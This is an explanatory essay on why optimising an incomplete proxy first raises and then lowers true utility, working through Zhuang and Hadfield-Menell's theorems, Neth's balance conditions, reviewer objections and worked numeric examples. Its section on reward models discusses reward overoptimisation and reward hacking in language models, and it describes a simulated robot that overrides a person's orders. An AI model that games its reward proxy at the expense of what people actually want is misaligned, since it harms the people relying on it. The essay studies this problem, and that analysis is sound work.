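# Why optimising an incomplete proxy first raises true utility and then lowers it, and whether this holds for every proxy

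## Proxies, true utility and the shape of the curve

A proxy is a measure that someone optimises in place of what they care about, usually because the real goal is hard to measure or to write down. Schools raise test scores as a stand-in for education, and governments raise GDP as a stand-in for welfare. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked what happens when the optimisation goes on for a long time. Often the real goal improves at first, levels off, and then gets worse while the proxy keeps improving. This pattern particularly interests computer scientists because they train AI systems to maximise a score that rarely covers everything the designers want.

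Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a university department that wants successful research and measures it by the number of papers published. At first, pushing for more papers helps. But time is limited, and staff start to save it where doing so doesn't affect the count, by taking on less significant questions and sending journals several variations of the same paper. If both quantities are plotted against the department's effort to raise the count, the number of papers rises throughout, while research success rises, levels off and then falls.

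Most of the vocabulary for describing this graph comes from a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). True utility is how good a state of the world is, judged by everything the person or group cares about. An attribute is one feature of the world that contributes to true utility. For the department, the number of papers and their originality are both attributes. An incomplete proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the rest are omitted attributes ("unmentioned" in the paper). Every attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

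Slack is unused resources. A department that nobody has pushed to publish has idle afternoons and half-finished drafts, so it can publish more without giving anything up. Once the slack is gone, each additional paper takes resources from other work. Optimisation pressure is how far the optimiser has pushed the proxy. Overoptimisation is the part of the curve after true utility peaks, where the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls.

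A second example of Neth's puts numbers on this. There are two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and true utility is their sum. Resources limit them by the rule 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either one costs twice as much as the unit before. Both have a floor of 0. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. Suppose the world starts with 2 of each, and the optimiser uses up the slack before it takes anything away from beauty:

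| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty (omitted) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.1 | 1.51 | 5.61 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The peak comes at the moment the slack runs out. After that, the last quarter-unit of happiness costs two whole units of beauty.

### Four claims about the fall

"Optimising a proxy backfires" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to run them together:

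- (a) The proxy's optimum is not the best state.
- (b) True utility falls after a peak.
- (c) True utility ends below where it started.
- (d) True utility can end arbitrarily low: for any level, however bad, the optimisation can finish beneath it.

The world of happiness and beauty shows that (a) can hold without (b), and (b) without (c). Its best state has about 3.32 of each, for a true utility of 6.64. The proxy's optimum yields only 4.25, so (a) holds wherever the world begins. If the world begins with none of either, the optimiser has no beauty to trade away, so true utility climbs from 0 to 4.25 without falling and (b) fails. In the run in the table, true utility peaks and then falls, but it ends at 4.25, slightly above its starting value of 4, so (b) holds and (c) does not. Starting with 3 of each leaves less slack. True utility then rises from 6 to about 6.58 before dropping to 4.25,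 so (c) holds as well.

If the world starts at its best state, true utility falls from the first step, with no initial rise. Neth allows for this possibility.

Claim (d) fails in all of these runs because no state has a true utility below 0. Whether it holds depends on how low beauty can go. If beauty could fall to −100, the optimiser would push it there to gain a little more happiness, and true utility would end near −95.7. Lowering beauty's minimum further would lower the final true utility without limit.

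It matters which of the four an argument supports. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns (d) and assumes the floors are low enough. Neth looks for conditions under which (a) or (c) holds without that assumption. An experiment can optimise a proxy only up to some point, so it can show (b), and sometimes (c), but not (d).

### Goodhart's law

This family of problems is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1970, at the Bank of England, he helped show that the demand for money in Britain followed a fairly stable statistical relationship. The Bank used the finding as one argument for dropping direct controls on credit, but within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Goodhart recalls in his 1997 memoir, *Whither Now?*, that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that they almost always failed worst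 for whichever measure of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. For a 1975 conference in Australia, he turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote", which said that when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity collapses.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces that rewording to Keith Hoskin and credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. Taken literally, it doesn't imply that true utility falls, because a measure can stop being informative while the true goal stays where it is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong law, under which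 it does harm, and only the strong law accounts for the fall in true utility.

Nor is there a single mechanism behind it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in the proxy.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
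- Causal: the act of intervening on the proxy breaks the link that made it informative.
- Adversarial: other people or systems, with goals of their own, exploit the proxy.

These failures often occur together. In the department, the number of papers tracked research success only while there was slack, which looks like an extremal failure. Staff who split one result into three papers to please the head of department add an adversarial element. The simple model of attributes and floors leaves out such strategic behaviour.

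### Reward models as proxies

Much of the experimental evidence comes from language models, where the proxy is usually a reward model. This is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. To train one, developers collect pairs of responses and ask people which they prefer. They then adjust the network so that the preferred response tends to get the higher number. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

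P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A person has a 50% chance of preferring A if the scores are equal, and about a 73% chance if A scores one point higher. Developers then optimise the language model for a high score.

Such scores no longer come only from human comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes training on another AI model's judgements and on automatic checks such as unit tests for code. An automatic check is an incomplete proxy in a fairly strict sense, because it scores only the final answer, not how the model reached it.

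A reward model fits the definition of an incomplete proxy less neatly. People who compare two responses can react to anything about them, so the comparisons don't exclude any attribute in advance. The reward model may still give the attributes the wrong weights, or may have learned to reward something that correlates with quality, like a confident tone. Neth treats these as different kinds of proxy from one that depends on only some of the attributes. If true utility falls as a reward model is optimised, that is therefore evidence about proxies in general, but only indirect evidence about incomplete ones.

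True utility is hard to measure because asking people about every response would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a gold reward model, a fixed scoring model that stands in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and used those as the proxies.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

Researchers use several units for the horizontal axis of the graph. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use time. In their theory, the optimiser changes the world a little at each moment, and the theorems describe what happens to true utility as time goes to infinity. Time in this sense has no fixed scale, so, as Neth points out, we can't infer how quickly the harm arrives without assuming more about the path the optimiser takes.

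Experiments need a countable measure of optimisation pressure. The simplest is the n in best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a language model, scores each with the proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 there is no optimisation, and a larger n means more pressure. The model never changes, which makes the method easy to study.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is a more general measure. It captures how far a model's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. If p(y) is the original probability of an output y, and q(y) is its probability after optimisation, then

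KL = the average of log(q(y)/p(y)), over outputs y drawn from q.

KL divergence is zero if optimisation has changed nothing, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of drawing outputs until one falls in a chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's original probability, so a set that had a probability of one quarter gives log 4, or about 1.39 nats.

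Best-of-4 moves the distribution less than this, because the best of four draws need not come from the top quarter. To work out how much less, rank all possible outputs by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n draws lands at rank u with probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which leans towards the top. The KL divergence is then the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n. This gives

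KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 that is 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats. The value grows slowly with n, reaching about 6 nats at a thousand samples and about 10 at the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues used in their largest test.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The derivation above assumes outputs are spread so smoothly that the same one never turns up twice. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Its KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. At n = 4 the true figure is about 0.46 nats. For long text, where any particular response is very unlikely, the formula is close as long as n is not too large.

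Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence works for comparing runs of one method, but should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. The main alternative to best-of-n is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, step by step, towards higher scores. They found that it uses far more KL than best-of-n does, both on the way to the peak and beyond it. A model can drift a long way in directions unrelated to the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

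### The question

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration, a small model of a recommender system with four attributes, true utility rises, flattens and then falls. They write that this happens for any combination of attributes in the proxy, and their graph shows it for every possible pair. If this held generally, a designer could not prevent the fall by choosing more carefully what to measure, and would have to change the proxy during optimisation, restrain the optimiser or stop it in time. But the illustration uses only four attributes, one formula for true utility and one starting point, which is too small a sample to show whether true utility eventually falls for every choice of attributes in the proxy.

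## The case that every fixed incomplete proxy eventually does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the recommender system to illustrate a general rule. They prove two theorems about a class of worlds and conclude from them that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off, whatever the starting point. A proxy is "fixed" if nobody revises it during optimisation.

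Hadfield-Menell traces the underlying idea to two earlier results in economics about paying people for only part of their work (*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, because the reward would draw time away from goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy described a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about what needs fixing. In both cases, a stronger reward for the measurable part of the job makes the rest of it worse.

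A simulation in the same thesis suggests that omitting relevant attributes from a model of someone's preferences is a worse mistake than including irrelevant ones. The robot inferred a person's preferences from their orders and could override orders that looked mistaken. Irrelevant attributes slowed the robot's learning, but the resulting loss had disappeared by step 100. When its model lacked attributes that the person cared about, it kept overriding good orders and never recovered.

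### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people care about. The model has four other ingredients:

- True utility, U(s), is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. More of anything is better, other things equal.
- A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states are affordable. C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of anything uses up resources. When C(s) is below zero, there is slack.
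- Each attribute i has a floor, bᵢ.
- The proxy depends on only J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L. The theorems require it to be continuous and strictly increasing in each of those J, but it need not give them the right weights.

A state is feasible if the available resources can support it and no attribute is below its floor. The world starts in a feasible state, and the optimiser changes it gradually, keeping it feasible throughout. In the long run the proxy must approach the highest value that any feasible state allows, or grow without limit if there is no highest value. Beyond that, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the optimiser's speed, its route or how it works. As Neth points out, the model therefore also applies to a school that pursues test scores.

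The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research edited by Rohin Shah, compares the resource to money. The amount is fixed, each attribute needs some, and an optimiser whose proxy includes only a few attributes will take money from the others.

### The recommender system, with numbers

In the paper's example, the designers of a recommender system care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum. The model represents the limits on users' attention and screen space by requiring the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100. Each extra unit of an attribute therefore uses more of this 100 than the one before. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. True utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5.

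The designers put ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The published graphs show that true utility rises and then falls for this pair, and that the change in true utility is eventually negative for all six possible pairs.

The numbers below are a reconstruction, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give no starting values and say only that diversity and well-being begin high. Suppose all four attributes start at 4.5 and have a floor of 0. True utility is then 18, and the squares add up to 81, which leaves 19 units of slack. Suppose also that the optimiser raises the two named attributes together, first by using up the slack and then by cutting the two omitted attributes together.

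| Each named attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 5.45 | 4.5 | 10.9 | 19.9 |
| 5.83 | 4 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| 6.40 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility peaks at about 19.9, when the slack runs out. It drops below its starting value once the omitted attributes fall under about 2.3 each, and it ends at 14.1. Between the peak and the end, the proxy gains 3.2, while the utility from the omitted attributes falls by 9. Since all four attributes start at the same value and count equally, a proxy made from any two of them gives the same curve.

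Naming more attributes softens the fall:

| Attributes named | Peak true utility | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 19.9 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 19.97 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Each value in the last column is 10√J, the sum of the J named attributes, which end up sharing the whole budget equally at 10/√J each. No proxy with J attributes can reach a higher true utility at its optimum. For example, a proxy that gave ad revenue twice the weight of engagement quality would end with 8.9 of the first and 4.5 of the second, for a true utility of 13.4 instead of 14.1.

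The formula doesn't depend on the starting point, so optimisation leaves people worse off than at the start only if true utility began above 10√J. For a proxy that names three attributes, this threshold is 17.3 out of a possible 20. The claim that people end up worse off whichever attributes the proxy omits therefore holds in this example only if true utility was already close to its maximum.

Other starting points give different curves. If all four attributes start at 3 and the proxy includes two of them, true utility rises from 12 to a peak of 18.8, then falls to 14.1. People still end up better off than if the optimiser had never run, though stopping at the peak would have been better.

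Starting ad revenue and engagement quality at 3, and diversity and well-being at 5, fits the paper's description better. True utility then starts at 16, and all six pairs produce the published rise and fall. It peaks at 20 if the proxy includes revenue and engagement, at 18.8 if it includes diversity and well-being, and at about 19.5 for the mixed pairs. In all six cases it ends at 14.1.

Now suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7. True utility is again 16, but the squares add up to 100, so there is no slack. If the proxy includes diversity and well-being, true utility falls from the first step, but if it includes revenue and engagement, true utility rises to 20 before it falls. The initial rise is therefore not guaranteed for every pair, and it can happen without slack.

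### Sensitivity

The other source of the rise is a better division of the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The top of the fraction is the true utility gained from a little more of the attribute, and the bottom is the resource this uses, so sensitivity is the gain in true utility per unit of resource. In the recommender example, it equals 1/(2sᵢ), which is 0.5 for an attribute at 1, about 0.07 for an attribute at 7, and 0.1 for each of the four attributes in the best state.

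Once the slack is gone, the optimiser can raise the proxy only by moving resources from attributes the proxy omits to those it includes. This raises true utility if true utility is more sensitive to the included attributes than to the omitted ones, and lowers it if it is less sensitive to them. When revenue and engagement start at 1 and the proxy includes them, each unit of budget moves from a use worth 0.07 to one worth 0.5, so true utility rises quickly. If the proxy includes diversity and well-being instead, resources move the other way and each step lowers true utility.

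In this example, if the optimiser wastes nothing, true utility therefore peaks once the slack is gone and the named attributes are no longer more sensitive than the omitted ones. After that, trading omitted attributes for named ones keeps getting worse, because the named attributes become less sensitive as they grow and the omitted ones become more sensitive as they shrink.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

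Theorem 1 describes where the optimisation ends. If the world settles in some final state, then every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the world settles in a state where some omitted attribute k is still above its floor.
2. Lower k by a tiny amount, small enough to keep it above the floor. The proxy doesn't depend on k, so its value stays the same. C is strictly increasing in k, so this frees some resources.
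3. Spend them on a named attribute j. Because C is continuous, there is some small increase in j that the freed resources can cover.
4. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than the one where the world settled. But the optimiser was supposed to approach the highest proxy value available, so it could not have settled there.

In the recommender example, one row of the table has the named attributes at 7 and the omitted ones at 1. From there, cutting both omitted attributes to 0.9 frees 0.38 units of budget, enough to raise the named ones to about 7.014. The proxy gains 0.027, while the omitted attributes lose 0.2 in total. An optimiser that maximises the proxy makes this trade because the loss doesn't affect the proxy.

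The theorem is about where resources go, and its proof never uses true utility, so it leaves open whether the result is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". If an omitted attribute matters very little, the best allocation may leave it at its minimum.

### When the final state is bad

Theorem 2 brings in true utility. It uses a label for bad outcomes: optimisation is u-costly if, whenever the proxy converges to its highest possible value, true utility ends up at or below the level u. (If the proxy only keeps returning close to its highest value, true utility need only keep returning to u or lower.)

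For a given true utility U and constraint C, the theorem states that these two conditions are equivalent:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on J < L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly if the floor of k is below B.

A set of this kind is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Leaving aside the floors, the first condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or unacceptable, however low we set the minimum standard for an acceptable state. This rules out a world in which ever larger gains in one attribute can always make up for ever deeper losses in another.

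The second condition introduces B last, so B can depend on the level u, the proxy and the choice of attribute k. For any chosen level of disaster, some floor is low enough to guarantee it, though a worse disaster may need a lower floor. In any one world the floors are already set and limit the damage, so "arbitrarily worse off" describes what happens across a series of worlds with lower and lower floors.

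Summaries of the result tend to leave out the condition that the floor be sufficiently low. The published text lists two criteria, including this one, but the paper's June 2020 supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, calls compactness "the key criterion". Hadfield-Menell's thesis also introduces compactness as the property that makes any incomplete proxy eventually leave the person worse off than at the start. Neth's world of happiness and beauty is a counterexample, because it satisfies compactness, yet true utility starts at 4, with 2 of each, and ends at 4.25. In an Imbue interview, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, Hadfield-Menell described the result more carefully, saying that either certain attributes reach a minimum or utility falls without bound "if you don't hit any environmental bounds".

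### How the proof works

The proof that compactness leads to harm reuses the trade from Theorem 1. Fix a level u, a proxy and an omitted attribute k. Among all acceptable states that satisfy the resource constraint, k has a lowest value B, because the set of these states is compact. Now suppose the floor of k is below B.

Let P be the highest proxy value among the acceptable states that also respect the floors. (If there are no such states, every feasible outcome is already worse than u and there is nothing to prove.) In a state that attains P, k is at B or above, so it is above its floor. The optimiser can therefore cut k a little, move the freed resources to a named attribute and raise the proxy above P. This means the highest available proxy value is above P, and an optimiser approaching it must eventually pass P. From then on true utility is below u, because no acceptable state has a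 proxy value above P.

The result doesn't depend on the algorithm, because the argument uses only the proxy value that the optimiser reaches. An optimiser that gives up as little as possible at each step will end up in the same region as one that doesn't, though perhaps much later. The same reasoning covers every proxy that omits at least one attribute with a low enough floor. It doesn't cover an optimiser that stalls before it reaches P.

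Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if compactness fails, at least one incomplete proxy does not eventually do harm. Without compactness, some attribute rises or falls without limit along a sequence of feasible, acceptable states. If it rises, a proxy containing only that attribute rises without limit as the optimiser visits these states in turn, while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. If it falls, the proxy can contain all the other attributes and be designed to rise along the sequence.

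Neth gives a simple example of such a world. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y, so moving one unit of resource from x to y raises true utility by 1, however low x already is. A proxy that includes only y therefore does no harm. If x cannot fall below −100, optimising the proxy gives y = 105 and a true utility of 110.

Other proxies can still do harm in this world. If the floor of y is also −100 and the proxy includes only x, the optimiser ends with x = 105, y = −100 and a true utility of −95. So when compactness fails, harm is still possible but no longer guaranteed for every proxy. Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it excludes any true utility with a lower limit.

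### Why the recommender example cannot show unlimited loss

The example in the published graphs doesn't quite fit the model, although according to the caption it meets the conditions of Theorem 2 and true utility therefore falls for every pair. The acceptable states within the budget do form a compact set, but the model also requires C to be strictly increasing in every attribute, and a sum of squares decreases as a negative attribute rises towards zero. An attribute at −3 uses as much of the budget as one at 3, because both squares are 9.

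Lowering the floors to −50 would therefore change nothing. An optimiser that had cut well-being to 0 would have no reason to cut it further, because doing so would use budget without raising the proxy. With two attributes named, true utility would still end at 14.1. No state within the budget in this world has a true utility below −20. The example can show a peak followed by a fall and, from a good enough start, a net loss, but it cannot show true utility ending arbitrarily low.

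A different constraint fixes this. Let each extra unit of an attribute cost twice as much as the last, as in the world of happiness and beauty, and require 2^s₁ + 2^s₂ + 2^s₃ + 2^s₄ ≤ 128. The best state again has 5 of each attribute, for a true utility of 20. If all four start at 4.5 and the proxy names two, true utility rises from 18 to about 19.7 before it falls. How far it falls depends on the floor of the omitted attributes:

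| Floor of each omitted attribute | Final proxy | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.95 | 11.95 |
| −10 | 12.00 | −8 |
| −100 | 12.00 | −188 |

As with happiness and beauty, a lower floor means a much larger loss of true utility for a tiny gain in the proxy. Lowering the floor from 0 to −100 raises the final proxy by less than 0.05 and reduces true utility by about 200 units.

In this world, B is about −16.2 if the disaster level is a true utility of 0. Any proxy that omits an attribute whose floor is below −16.2 will then end with true utility below 0, even if it includes the other three attributes. If the disaster level is −100, B is about −116.2.

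### Which worlds satisfy the condition

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more familiar set of conditions that guarantee it. According to their Proposition 1, it is enough that:

- the sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero;
- U and C are both additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of separate terms, one per attribute;
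- every extra unit of any attribute uses at least some fixed minimum amount of resource, η.

Sensitivity can diminish because people value each extra unit less than the last, as with a tenth news alert in one day. It can also diminish because each extra unit takes more resources, as when a site seeks more engagement from users who already spend most of their evening on it.

To see why this is enough, suppose the world changes in one fixed direction for ever. If no attribute falls, the resources needed grow by at least η per unit until they exceed the supply. So a direction that can be followed for ever must lower some attributes while raising others. The sensitivity of the rising attributes eventually drops below some number b, while that of the falling attributes doesn't decrease and so stays above some larger number a. Each unit of resource moved from the falling attributes to the rising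 ones then lowers true utility by at least a − b. Since every unit by which an attribute falls frees at least η of resource, the total loss grows at least in proportion to the distance travelled, and true utility eventually drops below any given level.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The world with doubling costs violates the third condition, because an extra unit of an attribute costs almost nothing when that attribute is far below zero, but this world still satisfies compactness.

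Separability is probably the hardest of the three to accept. In the recommender example, it would mean that an improvement in well-being is worth the same, and takes the same resources to achieve, whether the content is varied or monotonous. But only Proposition 1 needs separability, so Theorems 1 and 2 hold without it.

### What the reviewers doubted

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, has published the four reviews it received. None of the reviewers found an error in the mathematics. They mainly questioned how far the assumptions predetermined the result and whether the model resembles any real situation.

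The first reviewer wrote that the strict-increase assumptions "are doing a lot of work" and restated each theorem in ordinary language to show how little content it had. The reviewer's version of Theorem 2 is close to a tautology: moving the world arbitrarily far must make things arbitrarily bad unless it is possible to move it arbitrarily far without making them arbitrarily bad. This seems a fair description of compactness, but the theorem also shows that optimising any incomplete proxy will push the world that far if the floors allow it.

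The assumption that C strictly increases with every attribute is a more serious problem. It means that once the slack has gone, omitted attributes always compete with named ones for resources. In practice, an omitted attribute often supports a named one. Miserable users may leave the site, for example, reducing ad revenue. Maximising revenue could then mean keeping well-being above its floor, at whatever level brought in the most money. The sum of squares has a similar effect below zero. Raising a negative attribute towards zero frees resources, so the optimiser stops at zero even if the floor is much lower. Theorem 1 holds only if omitted attributes keep competing with named ones all the way down to their floors.

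The same reviewer suggested using a linear true utility and a convex constraint to make the results easier to follow. The recommender example, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added after the reviews, has both. The reviewer then raised the paper's score.

The second reviewer thought it fairly obvious that a utility function covering only some attributes could lead to large losses. The reviewer also asked why anyone should accept that U is continuous and strictly increasing, and doubted that people could specify such a model for a realistic problem with millions of states. The third reviewer welcomed a formal version of an argument that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had made informally. This reviewer mostly questioned whether the paper's remedies were practical.

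The fourth reviewer rejected the set-up, arguing that the model assumes an AI system that can perform any task, whereas the systems of 2020 had narrow jobs and engineers tested their objectives before release. The reviewer also doubted that a fixed list of numbers, combined into a single score, can represent human preferences.

The objection about general ability overstates what the model requires of its optimiser, which only has to be able to take resources away from the attributes that the proxy omits. A recommender system can do that by filling a feed with whatever earns the most from advertisers. Testing before release is a better reply to the theorems, because they describe the end of a long optimisation, and engineers who notice the decline can stop well before then.

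The meta-review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell noted concerns about real-world relevance, transparency and philosophy, but still recommended the paper as a useful example of "formalizing accepted lore".

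## The case that the fall depends on what the omitted attributes are worth

Compactness describes what would happen if an optimiser could push the world without limit. The philosopher Neth thinks the harm that proxies do has a different explanation. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2026), he accepts that optimising a fixed proxy tends to end badly. He also accepts Theorem 1, under which every omitted attribute ends at its floor. But he argues that whether this is bad depends on how much those attributes contribute to true utility, given their real-world floors.

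### Lowering the floor

In the world of happiness (x) and beauty (y), the proxy is x alone. If neither attribute can fall below 0, optimising the proxy brings true utility to about 4.25 wherever it started. That is a net loss if the world starts with 3 of each, and a slight gain if it starts with 2 of each.

Now lower the floor of beauty and leave everything else as it was:

| Floor of beauty | Final happiness | Final true utility | Net change from (2, 2) | Net change from (3, 3) |
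|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | +0.25 | −1.75 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 | −4.68 | −6.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −9.68 | −11.68 |

Theorem 2 guarantees losses like those in the lower rows once the floor is low enough, but it doesn't specify where the floor is. In this world, a true utility of 4 or more within the budget requires beauty of at least about −0.26. If the floor is below that, a world that starts at (2, 2) must end up worse off. With a floor of 0, it narrowly avoids this.

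### Two objections to compactness

Neth first objects that compactness is too weak. It doesn't depend on the floors, so it holds in all three rows of the table, including the one where a world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off. This is a problem if compactness is meant to explain the failures people actually see. A department can damage its research by chasing papers even if the worst research it could do is only mediocre.

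His second objection is that compactness is too strong a condition, because it excludes every true utility with a lower limit. Suppose no state has a true utility below some number m. Then requiring a true utility of at least m excludes nothing, so the set that has to be compact is every state within the budget, ignoring floors. C is strictly increasing, so lowering an attribute never breaks the budget. We can keep lowering it for ever without leaving the set, so the set isn't compact.

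To show why this matters, Neth replaces x + y with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), the S-shaped curve that the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn a gap in scores into a probability. The sigmoid ranks all states exactly as x + y does, but its values lie between 0 and 1, so compactness fails. From (3, 3), true utility rises from 0.9975 to 0.9986 and then drops to 0.9859, peaking at the same state as before. The optimiser does the same thing in both versions, even though compactness holds only for x + y.

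There are also reasons to think utility should have limits. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, for a prize that starts at $2 and doubles with every extra toss. The expected prize is infinite, but paying millions to play seems absurd, as *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out. If utility has no upper limit, the prizes can be amounts of utility instead of money, and if it has no lower limit, the same game can be built with losses. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that people with the preferences behind the paradox cannot assign the game any value that an outcome could have, and that such people violate an infinite version of a standard principle of rational choice. They don't attribute the problem to infinite utilities as such. The model of attributes and floors contains no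 gambles, but Neth suggests adding them by letting each attribute stand for an expected value.

A small change to the compactness condition would answer the second objection. The condition covers every number u, including numbers too low to be the true utility of any state. It could instead cover only levels that some state reaches. The sigmoid meets this restricted condition, because the states at least as good as a given one are the same as under x + y. The proof that compactness leads to harm still works, because it handles each level separately. It then shows that, for any given state, low enough floors make optimisation end at a lower true utility. The loss may be numerically small if true utility has a lower limit. The first objection is harder to answer, because no condition that ignores the floors can establish that they are low enough.

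### Minimal Balance

Neth proposes two conditions that do take account of the floors. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state that maximises true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, the proxy's optimum has all the omitted attributes at their floors, so it can't maximise true utility, which is claim (a).

Minimal Balance doesn't imply claim (b), that true utility falls after a peak, or claim (c), that it ends below where it started. The condition holds in the world of happiness and beauty whatever the starting point, because the best state includes some beauty. But if that world starts with no happiness and no beauty, true utility never falls.

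The condition can fail even if people care about the omitted attribute. Neth gives an example in which true utility is x + 2y, the constraint is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, both floors are 0 and the proxy is y. Here x is worth half as much as y, and the same level of it uses eight times as much of the resource. The best state has no x and about 3.58 of y, and optimising the proxy leads to that same state. There, putting a little more of the resource into x adds 0.18 to true utility per unit of resource, while putting it into y adds 0.24. In the world of happiness and beauty, by contrast, the proxy leads to a bad allocation, because at the end of the run a little of the resource would add 19 times as much true utility if it went to beauty instead of happiness.

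Minimal Balance also fails if attributes trade off at a constant rate. Suppose true utility is x + y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 8. Optimising a proxy that includes only x moves the world from (3, 3) to (8, 0), and true utility rises from 6 to 8, the most the constraint allows. Many other states, including (4, 4), also reach 8.

An earlier essay, *When Goodharting is optimal*, reaches a similar view through a different puzzle. A robot doesn't know which of two goals is right, and it can serve only one each turn. If every turn spent on a goal adds the same value, the robot does best to always serve the goal more likely to be right. With even slightly diminishing returns, it does best to keep switching between the two. The essay suggests that people fear extreme outcomes partly because they know their own preferences have diminishing returns. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship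 and no fun seems worse than one with both.

The best support for Minimal Balance is probably diminishing returns. Neth instead argues by analogy with bargaining, in which the attributes are parties dividing a fixed budget and the proxy is a deal that only some of them negotiated. He suggests that a good deal would give at least one of the absent parties something. But an attribute, unlike a party to a bargain, isn't entitled to a share, and in the example where each unit of x uses a lot of the budget, the best deal gives x nothing.

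### Actual Balance

The best feasible state is a demanding standard, and people may care more about whether optimisation improves on what they already have. Neth's stronger condition, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted attribute k both starts above its floor and is such that every feasible state with k at its floor is worse than the starting state. Optimisation ends with k at its floor, so true utility ends lower than it began, which is claim (c).

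Claim (a) also follows, because the best state is at least as good as the start, and the start is better than the proxy's optimum. Claim (b) follows if the peak can be the starting point. Claim (d), that true utility can end arbitrarily low, does not follow.

In the world of happiness and beauty with floors of 0, no state without beauty has a true utility above 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds from (3, 3), where true utility is 6, and fails from (2, 2), where it is 4. If the floor of beauty is −5, Actual Balance holds from both.

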